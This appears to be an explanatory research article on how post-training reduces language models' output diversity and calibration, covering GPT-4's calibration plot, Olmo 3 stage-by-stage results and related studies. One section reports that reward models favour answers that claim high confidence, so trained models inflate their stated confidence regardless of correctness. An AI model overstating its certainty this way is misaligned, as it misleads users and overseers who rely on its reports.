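This formula also covers filtering. If the reward is the logarithm of an answer's chance of acceptance, n rounds of filtering give the same result as RLHF with β = 1/n. Two rounds of FeedME in the idealized example are therefore equivalent to RLHF with that reward and β = 0.5. A model's narrow output alone does not show which method produced it.

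GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the formula to argue that loss of diversity often follows from the training objective itself, so even perfect optimization with unlimited computing power would produce it. With a β of 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely before training.

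A low β can also favor an answer that was originally rare. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, one good answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 1.7%, while another has a reward of 1.0 but a reference probability of about 0.3%. The first is more likely at a β of 0.15 and the second at 0.10, with the crossover at about 0.13. A penalty strong enough to preserve the reference model's variety can therefore also keep common answers more likely than better but rarer ones.

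*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the best policy does too, and it describes this as avoiding mode collapse. The proof is correct, but it only rules out a probability of exactly zero, and a user would never see an answer that is 10⁴³ times less likely than its rival. The two papers define mode collapse differently, and avoiding it in this paper's stricter sense does little to rule out the repetition that users noticed.

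### Why neither method rewards variety

The reward model scores one answer at a time. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, explained in a comment on janus's post that this matters because people's preferences often depend on what else the model might have answered, for example when they want several story ideas to choose from.

Rewarding answers one at a time gives the model no credit for offering that choice. Christiano thought a model could still learn a sensible mix in the limit, but might need orders of magnitude more labels. FeedME has the same limitation if labelers rate each sample on its own.

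Rewarding correct answers equally does not guarantee variety either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that KL-regularized training leaves the relative odds of two equally rewarded answers unchanged. If the reference model gives one of two such answers a much higher probability, the trained model will too.

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue that the gap can even widen during training. In their simplified model, the push toward an answer is its current probability multiplied by its advantage (how far its reward exceeds the average). Suppose two good answers have a reward of 1 and probabilities of 30% and 20%, and bad answers with a reward of 0 make up the other 50%. Both good answers have an advantage of 0.5, but the push is 0.15 toward the first and only 0.10 toward the second, so the first answer's lead grows even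 though both have the same reward.

This effect occurs only when some answers are worse than others. If every answer earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and nothing would change. The derivation also leaves out the KL penalty, which pulls the model back toward the reference odds. It therefore does not contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, who calculate where training with the penalty should end up if it runs perfectly.

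### Where diversity falls in open models

Calculations like these show how training could reduce diversity, but not which stage of training reduced it in a real model. Outsiders could not determine this for OpenAI's models because they did not have the training data. One commenter on janus's correction suggested training other models by several methods on known data instead, and researchers later did so.

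Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of RLHF and supervised models in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. The RLHF models coped better with inputs unlike their training data, but their outputs were less varied. When they summarized text, their answers were less diverse both for the same prompt and across prompts. For following instructions, however, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. The result therefore supports blaming RLHF for the loss of diversity on some tasks, but not all.

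In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced the loss of diversity stage by stage in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release the data and a copy of the model after each stage. They compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, math, code and stories. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

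All the versions came from the same base model but followed three training paths. The Think models first imitated about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models learned from a broader mix of sources. Both groups then had preference training with DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models had only reinforcement learning.

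| Training path | Change after SFT | Change after DPO | Change after reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The changes are in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks. Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest drop in the Think models, leaving little diversity for DPO to remove. DPO removed much more from the Instruct models.

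The Instruct row doesn't show that diversity rose during that model's supervised fine-tuning. The training started from the Think model after its own supervised fine-tuning, when it had only 38% of the base model's diversity, and the broader examples raised this to 62%. Supervised fine-tuning can thus restore diversity as well as reduce it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the wider range of sources, though they note that retraining a narrowed model may also have contributed.

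The RL-Zero result does not rule out RLHF as a cause, because the reinforcement learning in these models used rewards that a program could verify, such as whether a math answer was correct, instead of a reward model fitted to human preferences. It also had no KL penalty. Of the three stages, DPO is the closest to RLHF because it learns from preferences, but an AI model judged some of the pairs. The Olmo 3 comparison shows that supervised fine-tuning can cause a large loss without RLHF, but it does not show that RLHF is harmless.

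Some of the variety in the RL-Zero models' answers came from mistakes. These models got 50% to 61% of grade-school math problems right, compared with 93% for the final Think model and 80% for the final Instruct model.

### Removing mistakes or removing good answers

Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements using only correct answers, to find out how much of the loss came from removing wrong ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, and on math, 57% to 64% did. The figure was 38% on one set of programming tasks and less than 10% on another, where nearly all the lost variety had been errors.

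Stories have no correct answers, so this explanation does not apply to them in the same way. The base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories per prompt, and the final Think and Instruct models produced about 2.6. Yet a language model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A developer comparing one story from each model would have seen a large improvement.

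The stories also support Gwern's objection to measuring only word choice. In the Think models, a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Other researchers have blamed different stages of training. Karouzos and colleagues cite one earlier study that blamed DPO for the loss in storytelling, one that blamed the reward step in creative tasks, and one that blamed supervised fine-tuning in reasoning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. In one test after training, all the answers to a question had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions.

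Liu's result conflicts with the results for the Think models if it is meant to apply to every model. It fits the Instruct models better, since DPO caused a substantial further loss of diversity in them after broader supervised training. The studies used different models, data and tasks, so they do not support a general rule about which stage is responsible. The Olmo 3 results suggest that this depends partly on how much diversity is left when each stage begins.

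In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested several training methods by training models to favor one side on everyday decisions where cultural values differ, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4. They also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama-3.1 with RLHF.

With every method, the models increasingly took the trained side when answering neutral questions. Under supervised fine-tuning, they chose it on nearly all the test questions well before they had seen every training example once. The training used only multiple-choice questions, but the shift extended to answers in the models' own words and to topics left out of training. This makes it more plausible that the narrowing in text-davinci-002 could have spread beyond the kinds of text in its training examples,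 as janus suspected.

The effect also grew when Dierking and colleagues weakened the penalty for moving away from the base model in RLHF and DPO, as the formula for the best policy predicts. Their experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning can make one kind of answer dominant without RLHF, but they did not design it to rank the methods or to imitate a commercial model's training.

### Why the favored answers may be the typical ones

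These experiments leave open why labelers would prefer a few answers when many are equally good. Zhang and colleagues propose that people tend to prefer familiar, predictable text. They call this typicality bias and model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's actual quality and α is the strength of the bias. They use an answer's probability under the base model as a measure of how typical it is. Inserting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

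π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Among equally good answers, only the first factor matters, and raising it to a power above 1 has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the power is 4, and a 60/40 split between two equally good jokes becomes 84/16. Without the bias, the split would stay at 60/40.

To look for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5.

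These estimates support a preference for typical text, but two equally correct responses can still differ in other ways. The clearer one, for example, may be both more probable and more helpful. The estimates also depend on the rating scale and on average probabilities per token, so they cannot simply be combined with another system's β to predict how much diversity that system will lose.

Typicality bias alone also does not explain text-davinci-002's random numbers. It would strengthen the base model's existing preferences, but 97 was not code-davinci-002's most common choice, and janus found the two models' preferences to be unrelated. Something else in the training must have made 97 more likely. Typicality bias better explains stock jokes and familiar stories than this result.

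To restore diversity, Zhang and colleagues ask a model for several answers, with a probability for each, instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues tested a different change, stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answered, and concluded that changes at the time of use cannot fix the problem on their own. Both results can be true if a trained model can still produce much of its original variety but does not do so in response to ordinary requests.

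### When fine-tuned models are too varied

Skobelev and colleagues found that more supervised fine-tuning can make a model's answers more varied, so it does not always narrow a model. They measured how often two answers to the same prompt match, then divided the model's rate by the rate for the people or data it was supposed to imitate. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as its target. Above 1 it is too repetitive, and below 1 it is too varied.

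For example, if people choose evenly among four answers, two of them will agree 25% of the time. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, two of its answers will agree 52% of the time. The ratio is therefore about 2.1.

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-following models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before this training, three of the models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. With enough survey data, all four came close to 1. They also ran the experiment on programming problems, measuring the similarity between programs instead of exact matches. The models started with ratios between 0.74 and 1.64, so some were more varied than the human programmers. Fine-tuning moved the ratios toward 1, whether they started above or below it.

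They conclude that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to make models repetitive. With limited data, a model's output can be more or less diverse than the target, and more data brings it closer. This is consistent with the large loss in the Think models, whose examples came from only two other models, because a model that matches its examples well can still have narrow output if the examples are narrow.

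Researchers can sometimes trace a repeated pattern to training examples. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno linked an open model's recurring stories about the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Doing the same for text-davinci-002 would require the demonstrations and top-rated samples used in FeedME, and the identity of the models that wrote the samples. OpenAI has not published these, so outsiders cannot tell whether text-davinci-002 copied a narrow set of examples or became more repetitive than its examples.

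## What does the GPT-4 calibration plot show, and did outsiders confirm it?

GPT-4's token probabilities matched its accuracy closely on a set of multiple-choice questions before post-training and much less closely afterward. OpenAI made this comparison and published it with the model in March 2023. Outside researchers later found similar losses of calibration in open models and found GPT-4 poorly calibrated on other tasks. The outsiders who tested GPT-4 used neither the base model nor the finished model's token probabilities, so they did not repeat OpenAI's comparison, which requires both.

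### What OpenAI measured

The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. OpenAI took the log-probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and used all four to make a reliability diagram.

The figure has two panels, which use the same questions. In the left panel, labeled "pre-train", the base model's results lie close to the diagonal, and its ECE is 0.007. In the right panel, labeled "ppo" after the reinforcement learning algorithm, the post-trained model's results depart from the diagonal, and its ECE is 0.074, about ten times as high. The plot appears in the report's limitations section, next to a warning that GPT-4 can be confidently wrong and may not double-check its work.

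On the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI tried, GPT-4's base model and RLHF model did equally well on average. Post-training greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, although OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF data contained any of those questions. If accuracy on the MMLU questions also stayed the same, post-training changed GPT-4's confidence in its answers but not how often they were right.

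### How large is an error of 0.074?

An average gap of 7.4 percentage points is larger than it may sound, because GPT-4 answers most MMLU questions correctly and so has little room to be overconfident.

Suppose a model always gives one option 100% and the other three 0%, and its choice is correct 86.4% of the time. That was the GPT-4 base model's score on MMLU when it saw five worked examples first. For the chosen options, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 13.6 points. The other options have a probability of zero but are correct 4.5% of the time on average. The ECE over all four options is therefore

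¼ × 0.136 + ¾ × 0.045 = 0.068

If the ECE counts every answer option, a model that always gave its chosen answer 100% probability would score 0.068, slightly less than the post-trained GPT-4's 0.074. If the ECE counts only the top answer, as in many other papers, the same model would score 0.136, and GPT-4's 0.074 would be about half of that. The OpenAI report doesn't specify which version it uses.

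This comparison is rough because the model's accuracy on the plotted questions may not have been 86.4%. If it was 80%, complete certainty in every answer would give an ECE of 0.10 over all four options. Even so, 0.074 is a large part of the ECE that simple overconfidence could produce in a model as accurate as GPT-4.

### What the plot leaves out

OpenAI used a subset of MMLU but did not say which subset or how many questions it contained. The plot also doesn't show how many options fell into each bin. A bin far from the diagonal matters less if it holds only a few options.

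The figure shows the model before any post-training and after PPO, but at no stage in between. In OpenAI's published RLHF recipe, supervised fine-tuning comes before PPO, so the loss could have happened at either stage or both. OpenAI confirms in the report that it fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF but withholds further details of the training method and data, citing competition and safety.

Multiple-choice questions are also an unusual use of a chatbot. The plot does not cover answers in the model's own words or the confidence it states in words. Some early readers missed the second point. In an online discussion of the release, one supposed that OpenAI had asked GPT-4 how likely its answers were to be right, and that RLHF had taught the model to exaggerate to please people. Paul Christiano replied that "calibration" without further explanation almost always refers to probabilities read directly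 from the model. The figure's caption mentions logprobs, which supports his reading.

### Anthropic's earlier result

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had reported the same effect in an RLHF model in July 2022, eight months before OpenAI released GPT-4. They considered it unsurprising, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever behavior earns the most reward.

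Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem. When there are two options, a temperature of T raises the odds between them to the power 1/T. An answer with a probability of 99% has odds of 99 to 1. At T = 2.5, the odds become 99^0.4, or about 6.3 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. Similarly, 99.9% becomes 94%, 90% becomes 71%, and 60% becomes 54%.

One temperature setting worked for all three sets of questions, so training had probably sharpened the model's probabilities by a similar amount on each. A developer could therefore correct the model's confidence without knowing which of the three sets a question came from. Kadavath and colleagues saw a parallel in Anthropic's tests for gender bias, where RLHF models had scored much like a base model at a lower temperature.

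The good calibration of GPT-4's base model was also consistent with other results. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with model size. Zhu, Xu and colleagues later found the same in Pythia, a family of eight open base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, 2023). On MMLU, all the Pythia models did little better than guessing, but the larger ones were less confident in their answers and so had a lower ECE.

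OpenAI published no version of its calibration plot at a higher temperature, so it is unclear whether raising the temperature would mostly undo GPT-4's loss of calibration.

### Why choosing the best answer looks like overconfidence

Christiano did not think the plot showed that RLHF had made GPT-4 dishonest. With a suitable prompt, a base model's probabilities for A and B can reflect how likely each answer is to be right. RLHF instead trains a model to give the response that people will rate most highly. If A has an 80% chance of being right, Christiano would usually want the model to answer A every time, or better still "probably A", rather than answer B a fifth of the time.

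A model that always answers A in such cases is right 80% of the time, while one that answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If training rewards only correct answers, it will push the model's probability of answering A toward 100%, even though A is still right only 80% of the time. That probability then describes what the model will do and no longer how likely the answer is to be right.

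The KL penalty stops this process partway. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model before RLHF gives an answer a well-calibrated probability of p. On average, this answer earns p and the alternative earns 1 − p. According to the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the logarithm of the odds after training is

ln [ p / (1 − p) ] + (2p − 1) / β

The table uses a β of 0.3, then applies Anthropic's temperature of 2.5 to the result.

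| Probability before RLHF | After RLHF | After RLHF, at a temperature of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 61% |
| 80% | 97% | 79% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 92% |

In this idealized case, RLHF makes the model badly overconfident, and adjusting a single temperature restores nearly all the original probabilities. The close match depends on the choice of β, so it is not evidence about Anthropic's settings. But the example does show that Christiano's explanation is consistent with the repair reported by Kadavath and colleagues. If training rewards only correctness, the sharpened probabilities still contain most of the information about which answers are doubtful.

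Christiano's account does not explain everything in the plot. If GPT-4 always gave its best answer a probability of 100%, every option would be at either 0% or 100% on the horizontal axis, but the post-trained model also gave some options probabilities in between. One commenter also noticed that its calibration was much better for probabilities of 10% to 40% than for 60% to 90%, and asked why. The tendency to pick the best answer does not by itself predict that pattern.

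Another commenter accepted the explanation but still thought something had gone wrong. For a plain factual question, training could use a proper scoring rule, such as log-loss, under which a model scores best by giving its true probabilities. Christiano agreed that RLHF probably does not amount to such a rule, even when the model must state its uncertainty as a number, because the learned reward handles quantitative tradeoffs poorly. He considered this a separate matter from the plot. The commenter replied that it is still nice to have a model whose training directly rewards calibrated token probabilities.

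The loss can matter in practice, for example when a company uses token probabilities to decide which answers a person should check. If the company reviews every answer below 90%, it would review a base model's answer with a probability of 80%. In the table, RLHF raises that probability to 97%, so the answer would go to the customer unchecked.

The loss would matter less to ordinary users if the model replied "probably A" when it was unsure. Christiano expected a model's stated probabilities to be much worse than a base model's token probabilities. He also thought RLHF would probably leave the stated probabilities about as good as before, or modestly improve them if the developers trained carefully. The plot cannot test either prediction, but later studies provide evidence about both.

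### What outsiders could measure in GPT-4

Outsiders could read text-davinci-002's token probabilities through the API, but in 2023 widely used RLHF models generally did not provide them, according to *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). Tian and colleagues therefore estimated GPT-4's confidence by sampling ten answers to each question and taking the share that agreed with the most common one. A second language model judged whether differently worded answers meant the same thing.

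They compared this estimate with verbalized confidence. In one version, GPT-4 gave its best guess and the probability that it was correct. In another, it gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the one with the highest probability. GPT-4 answered 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions from TruthfulQA, without seeing any answer options.

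| Source of GPT-4's confidence | ECE on TriviaQA | ECE on SciQ | ECE on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess with a stated probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses with stated probabilities | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

GPT-4's stated probabilities were better calibrated than its samples on all three sets. Asking for four guesses improved its calibration a great deal on the two harder sets. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology research, which found that people become less overconfident when they consider how they might be wrong. The figures are not comparable with OpenAI's 0.074 because the task is different and Tian and colleagues describe an ECE based on squared gaps.

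A lower ECE did not always mean that GPT-4's confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Tian and colleagues also measured a model's accuracy when it answers only the questions it is most confident about. On SciQ, this score was 0.820 for the samples and 0.815 with four guesses, so the stated probabilities were closer to GPT-4's overall accuracy but no better at identifying its mistakes. On TruthfulQA, the score rose from 0.462 to 0.619, so there the stated probabilities did separate right answers from wrong ones better.

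In the same experiment, Tian and colleagues tried a version of Anthropic's temperature repair, fitting a temperature on a fifth of the questions and testing it on the rest. The ECE of GPT-4's samples fell only from 0.219 to 0.165 on SciQ and from 0.445 to 0.334 on TruthfulQA. This looks much less successful than the repair in 2022, but estimating each probability from ten samples may be part of the reason. If a model gives an answer 90% of the time, all ten samples will agree in 35% of cases, and the estimated probability will be 100%. No temperature can lower an estimate of exactly 100%. However, doubling the number of samples for ChatGPT did not meaningfully improve its calibration, so coarse sampling is unlikely to explain the whole error.

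ChatGPT and Claude 2, an Anthropic model, also had a lower ECE on all three sets when they gave four guesses. Results for the older Claude 1 were mixed. On SciQ, its ECE was 0.216 for samples, 0.265 for one guess with a stated probability and 0.151 for four. Verbalized confidence can therefore recover some of the calibration lost in the samples, but how much it helps depends on the model and the wording of the request.

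Tian and colleagues compared two ways of measuring the same post-trained model, so their results don't directly test Christiano's first prediction. To test it, they would have needed the token probabilities of GPT-4's base model.

*Are language models good at making predictions*, a forum post, examined GPT-4's stated probabilities on about 5,000 questions about whether something would happen. Events to which GPT-4 gave a probability of 80% happened only about 60% to 75% of the time, and those to which it gave 20% happened about 35% to 40% of the time. It was well calibrated on sports and very badly calibrated on a "personal" category. The results for individual categories are uncertain because the questions were split into 16 categories and then into probability bins, with an average of only about 16 questions in each bin.

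The post shows that GPT-4 could also be overconfident when it stated its confidence in words. But the questions asked for forecasts, which are harder to get right than most exam questions, and the post doesn't compare GPT-4 with its base model. GPT-4 might have been just as overconfident about these questions before post-training.

### Which stage of training does the damage?

Tian and colleagues compared a model before and after post-training using Llama-2-70B, which Meta had released as both a base model and a chat version. The chat version's token probabilities were generally less well calibrated than the base model's. This is close to an independent repetition of OpenAI's plot on another company's model, and like that plot, it covers only the start and end of post-training.

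Zhu and colleagues started with LLaMA-7B, an older Meta base model, fine-tuned it on instructions with example answers, and then trained one of the resulting models further with PPO. At each stage, they measured ECE on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in sentences from Wikipedia, and answering MMLU questions.

Zhu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning generally made calibration worse, and increasingly so as training went on. PPO then caused no significant further harm, even after three passes through the data, so they conclude that RLHF roughly maintains the model's existing calibration.

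The comparison is uneven, however. During supervised fine-tuning, they updated all the parameters of the model that later went through PPO. For PPO itself they used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small number of new ones. In their own experiments, supervised fine-tuning with LoRA harmed calibration much less than full fine-tuning did, so PPO may have looked harmless partly because LoRA limited how much it could change the model. Also, the preference data came from GPT-4's rankings of answers written by several language models, not from people's rankings.

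The finding about supervised fine-tuning is better supported, because Zhu and colleagues varied the data as well as the method. Training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model, harmed calibration the most. OpenAssistant, which thousands of volunteers wrote, did less harm when the researchers used the same number of examples from each dataset. On MMLU, the first pass through the OpenAssistant data improved on the base model's calibration, perhaps because the model became better at following instructions, but later passes made calibration worse.

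Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the two datasets are. Alpaca was generated from only 175 human-written examples, and its answers form tight clusters when mapped by meaning, while the OpenAssistant answers are more evenly spread. The explanation is plausible, but the datasets also differ in style and in who wrote them, so the experiment does not isolate variety as the cause.

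These results suggest that GPT-4 may have lost some of its calibration and become overconfident before PPO began, if OpenAI continued supervised fine-tuning after log-loss on new examples started to rise, as it had with InstructGPT. The same plot for the model after supervised fine-tuning alone would settle this, but OpenAI has not published it.

In the Mistral-7B comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, DPO left the model much worse calibrated than supervised fine-tuning alone, which suggests that a different stage is responsible. They measured confidence by grouping sampled answers by meaning, while Zhu and colleagues used the probability of a single token. DPO is also a different method from PPO with LoRA. Both studies found that post-training can damage calibration, but they do not establish which stage is usually responsible.

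Nakkiran and colleagues extended the finding to open-ended questions, which OpenAI's plot does not cover. In their experiments, instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated, whether they answered with a single word, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning.

Their theory explains why base models should be calibrated, but it does not predict how large a post-trained model's calibration error will be or rule out a well-calibrated one. The Qwen3 models had lower ECE after post-training than before, which is unusual but consistent with the theory.

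### The effect of the question format

A change in the prompt can look like an effect of training. Kadavath and colleagues found that their base models were better calibrated with five worked examples in the prompt than with none. They also found that base models tend to overestimate the probability that their own answers are true. When asked whether an answer it had just written was true, a model gave poorly calibrated probabilities unless the prompt contained examples of the task.

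This strengthens the objection in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only as chatbots. A chat format marks the answer as the model's own, so a model with too much confidence in its own answers might look overconfident even if training had not changed its probabilities in general.

The same doubt applies to GPT-4. OpenAI reports using five worked examples for the base model's main MMLU score but doesn't give the prompts used for the calibration plot. If the two panels used different formats, the prompt could account for some of the difference between 0.007 and 0.074. Training very probably accounts for some of it too, since Zhu and colleagues used the same prompts for all their fine-tuned models and still saw calibration worsen from one training pass to the next.

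### Rewards for sounding confident

Christiano attributes overconfidence to a model learning to give correct answers as often as possible. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found another cause, which affects verbalized confidence. The reward models they tested preferred answers that claimed high confidence, regardless of quality.

They took pairs of answers, one better than the other, from the RewardBench dataset and added a random confidence score to the end of each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. In the clearest test, the two answers were identical except for this score. The reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence version, even when the answer was the worse one of its original pair. When the better answer had a low score and the worse answer a high one, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often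 than they did without scores.

A likely reason is that reward models' training data rarely includes requests for a confidence score. The reward model never learns that confidence should depend on whether the answer is right, and it may give higher scores to answers that state high confidence.

Leng and colleagues also compared two supervised models, one based on Llama 3 and one on Llama 2, before and after preference training, which used PPO for one model and DPO for the other. The models answered common-sense questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Their ratings varied a good deal before the training and were mostly near the top of the scale after it. This counts against Christiano's expectation that RLHF would leave stated confidence about as good as before, at least for models of this size. It is compatible with Tian and colleagues' finding that stated confidence was better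 than agreement among samples in most of their tests, because a model's stated confidence can get worse during RLHF and still be more reliable than agreement among its samples.

To test whether the reward was responsible, Leng and colleagues changed it. In one method, they trained the reward model further so that it rewarded high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. On grade-school math problems, this lowered a Llama 3 model's ECE by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary PPO and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. Asking for a confidence score in the training prompts without correcting the reward model worked less well. The difference supports their view that the reward was part of the problem.

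Their other method leaves the reward model as it is and adjusts each score during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2 (r − average r) (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, the average is taken over recent answers, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. An answer with a reward of 2 gets 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.4 if it states 20%. An answer with a reward of 0 gets −0.8 at 90% and 0.6 at 20%, so stating high confidence in a poor answer now lowers the model's reward.

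This also reduced ECE, but it is not a proper scoring rule. Because the adjustment is proportional to s − 0.5, a model gains most by stating 100% when the expected reward is above average and 0% when it is below average, never by stating a value in between, such as 70%. The method also treats a high reward as a sign that the answer is correct, but people can prefer a wrong answer.

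## What did OpenAI test before release, and what did it already know?

The tests OpenAI published for its instruction-following models mostly scored one answer at a time, so they could not show whether a model's answers to the same prompt had become alike. OpenAI researchers already knew that training on human feedback could push a model into a single pattern, having described the risk in a 2020 paper that includes an extreme example. OpenAI did measure GPT-4's loss of calibration, but released the model anyway.

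### The InstructGPT tests

OpenAI describes its testing of the InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. In the main test, labelers compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt to help it follow instructions. A second group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

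Labelers also rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered eleven yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instructions, made up facts or gave harmful advice. None of the questions was about whether the answer resembled the model's other answers.

OpenAI also tested for truthfulness, toxicity and social bias. In tasks such as summarization, where all the information should come from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but had no advantage without that request. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

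OpenAI also ran public language benchmarks to check whether the models had lost any abilities. RLHF had made them worse at reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and translation from French, which OpenAI calls an "alignment tax". Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the RLHF stage recovered most of the loss. OpenAI also tried a stronger KL penalty, but this lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on two reading benchmarks.

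OpenAI was therefore looking for side effects and changed its training when it found one. Both changes could also have affected how varied the answers were, but OpenAI judged them by reward, labeler preference and benchmark scores.

The paper contains no separate evaluation of text-davinci-002. It covers models that OpenAI trained on demonstrations and with RLHF, not with FeedME. Its tests show what OpenAI usually measured at the time, but they are only indirect evidence of what the company checked before releasing text-davinci-002.

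### The GPT-4 tests

OpenAI tested GPT-4 more broadly. It gave the RLHF model a range of exams written for people, and the model scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. GPT-4 also scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model on nine internal sets of questions designed to bring out factual errors. More than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk red-teamed the model, meaning they tried to make it behave badly. OpenAI used their findings in training, for example to teach GPT-4 to refuse requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals.

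OpenAI's main results for GPT-4 on standard benchmarks such as MMLU came from the base model, so they could not show any damage from post-training. However, OpenAI did compare the base and post-trained models on exam questions, TruthfulQA and calibration.

In the test closest to ordinary use, OpenAI sampled one response from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5 for each of 5,214 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT or the API. Labelers saw each pair in random order, without knowing which model had written which response, and chose the one they thought the user would have wanted. They chose GPT-4's response on 70.2% of the prompts.

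Before the test, OpenAI removed very short prompts and overly common ones. This makes sense when testing quality, because a few popular requests could otherwise dominate the result. But a repetitive model would give the same answer to the most people on those common prompts.

### Why these scores cannot show repetition

Let q(x, y) be the average rating that labelers would give to answer y to prompt x. If π(y|x) is the model's probability of giving that answer, its expected score on the prompt is

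score(x) = Σ π(y|x) × q(x, y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose labelers would give each of 100 different stories a rating of 6. A model that tells each story 1% of the time scores 6, and so does a model that tells one of them every time. Collecting 100 answers per prompt does not solve the problem if labelers still rate each answer separately and the developer only averages the ratings.

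A test like this can even give a higher score to a model with less varied output. If one of the stories scores 6.2 and the other 99 score 6.0, the varied model averages 6.002, while a model that tells only the best story averages 6.2. Preference tests have the same weakness, because a model's win rate is just its answers' average chance of beating an answer from the other model.

The loss of diversity shows up when users want several stories to choose from. Suppose one model repeats the same story, another writes a different one each time, and a user has a 30% chance of liking each different story, independently of the others. If users got a single story, 30% would like it, whichever model wrote it. If they could ask for five and keep their favorite, still only 30% would get a story they liked from the repetitive model, but 83% would from the varied one (1 − 0.7⁵).

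Random numbers are a clearer case. A labeler who sees the answer "97" has no reason to mark it down, because every number in the range is a correct answer. The fault is only in how often the model gives each one.

OpenAI already had some of the data it needed to look for repetition. To train InstructGPT's reward model, labelers ranked several responses to the same prompt, though the responses did not necessarily come from the same model. To predict how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, OpenAI had smaller models attempt each problem repeatedly and scored the attempts by whether the programs worked. It could have used the same attempts to measure how much the programs differed, although variety matters less in code than in stories.

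### What OpenAI's researchers had seen

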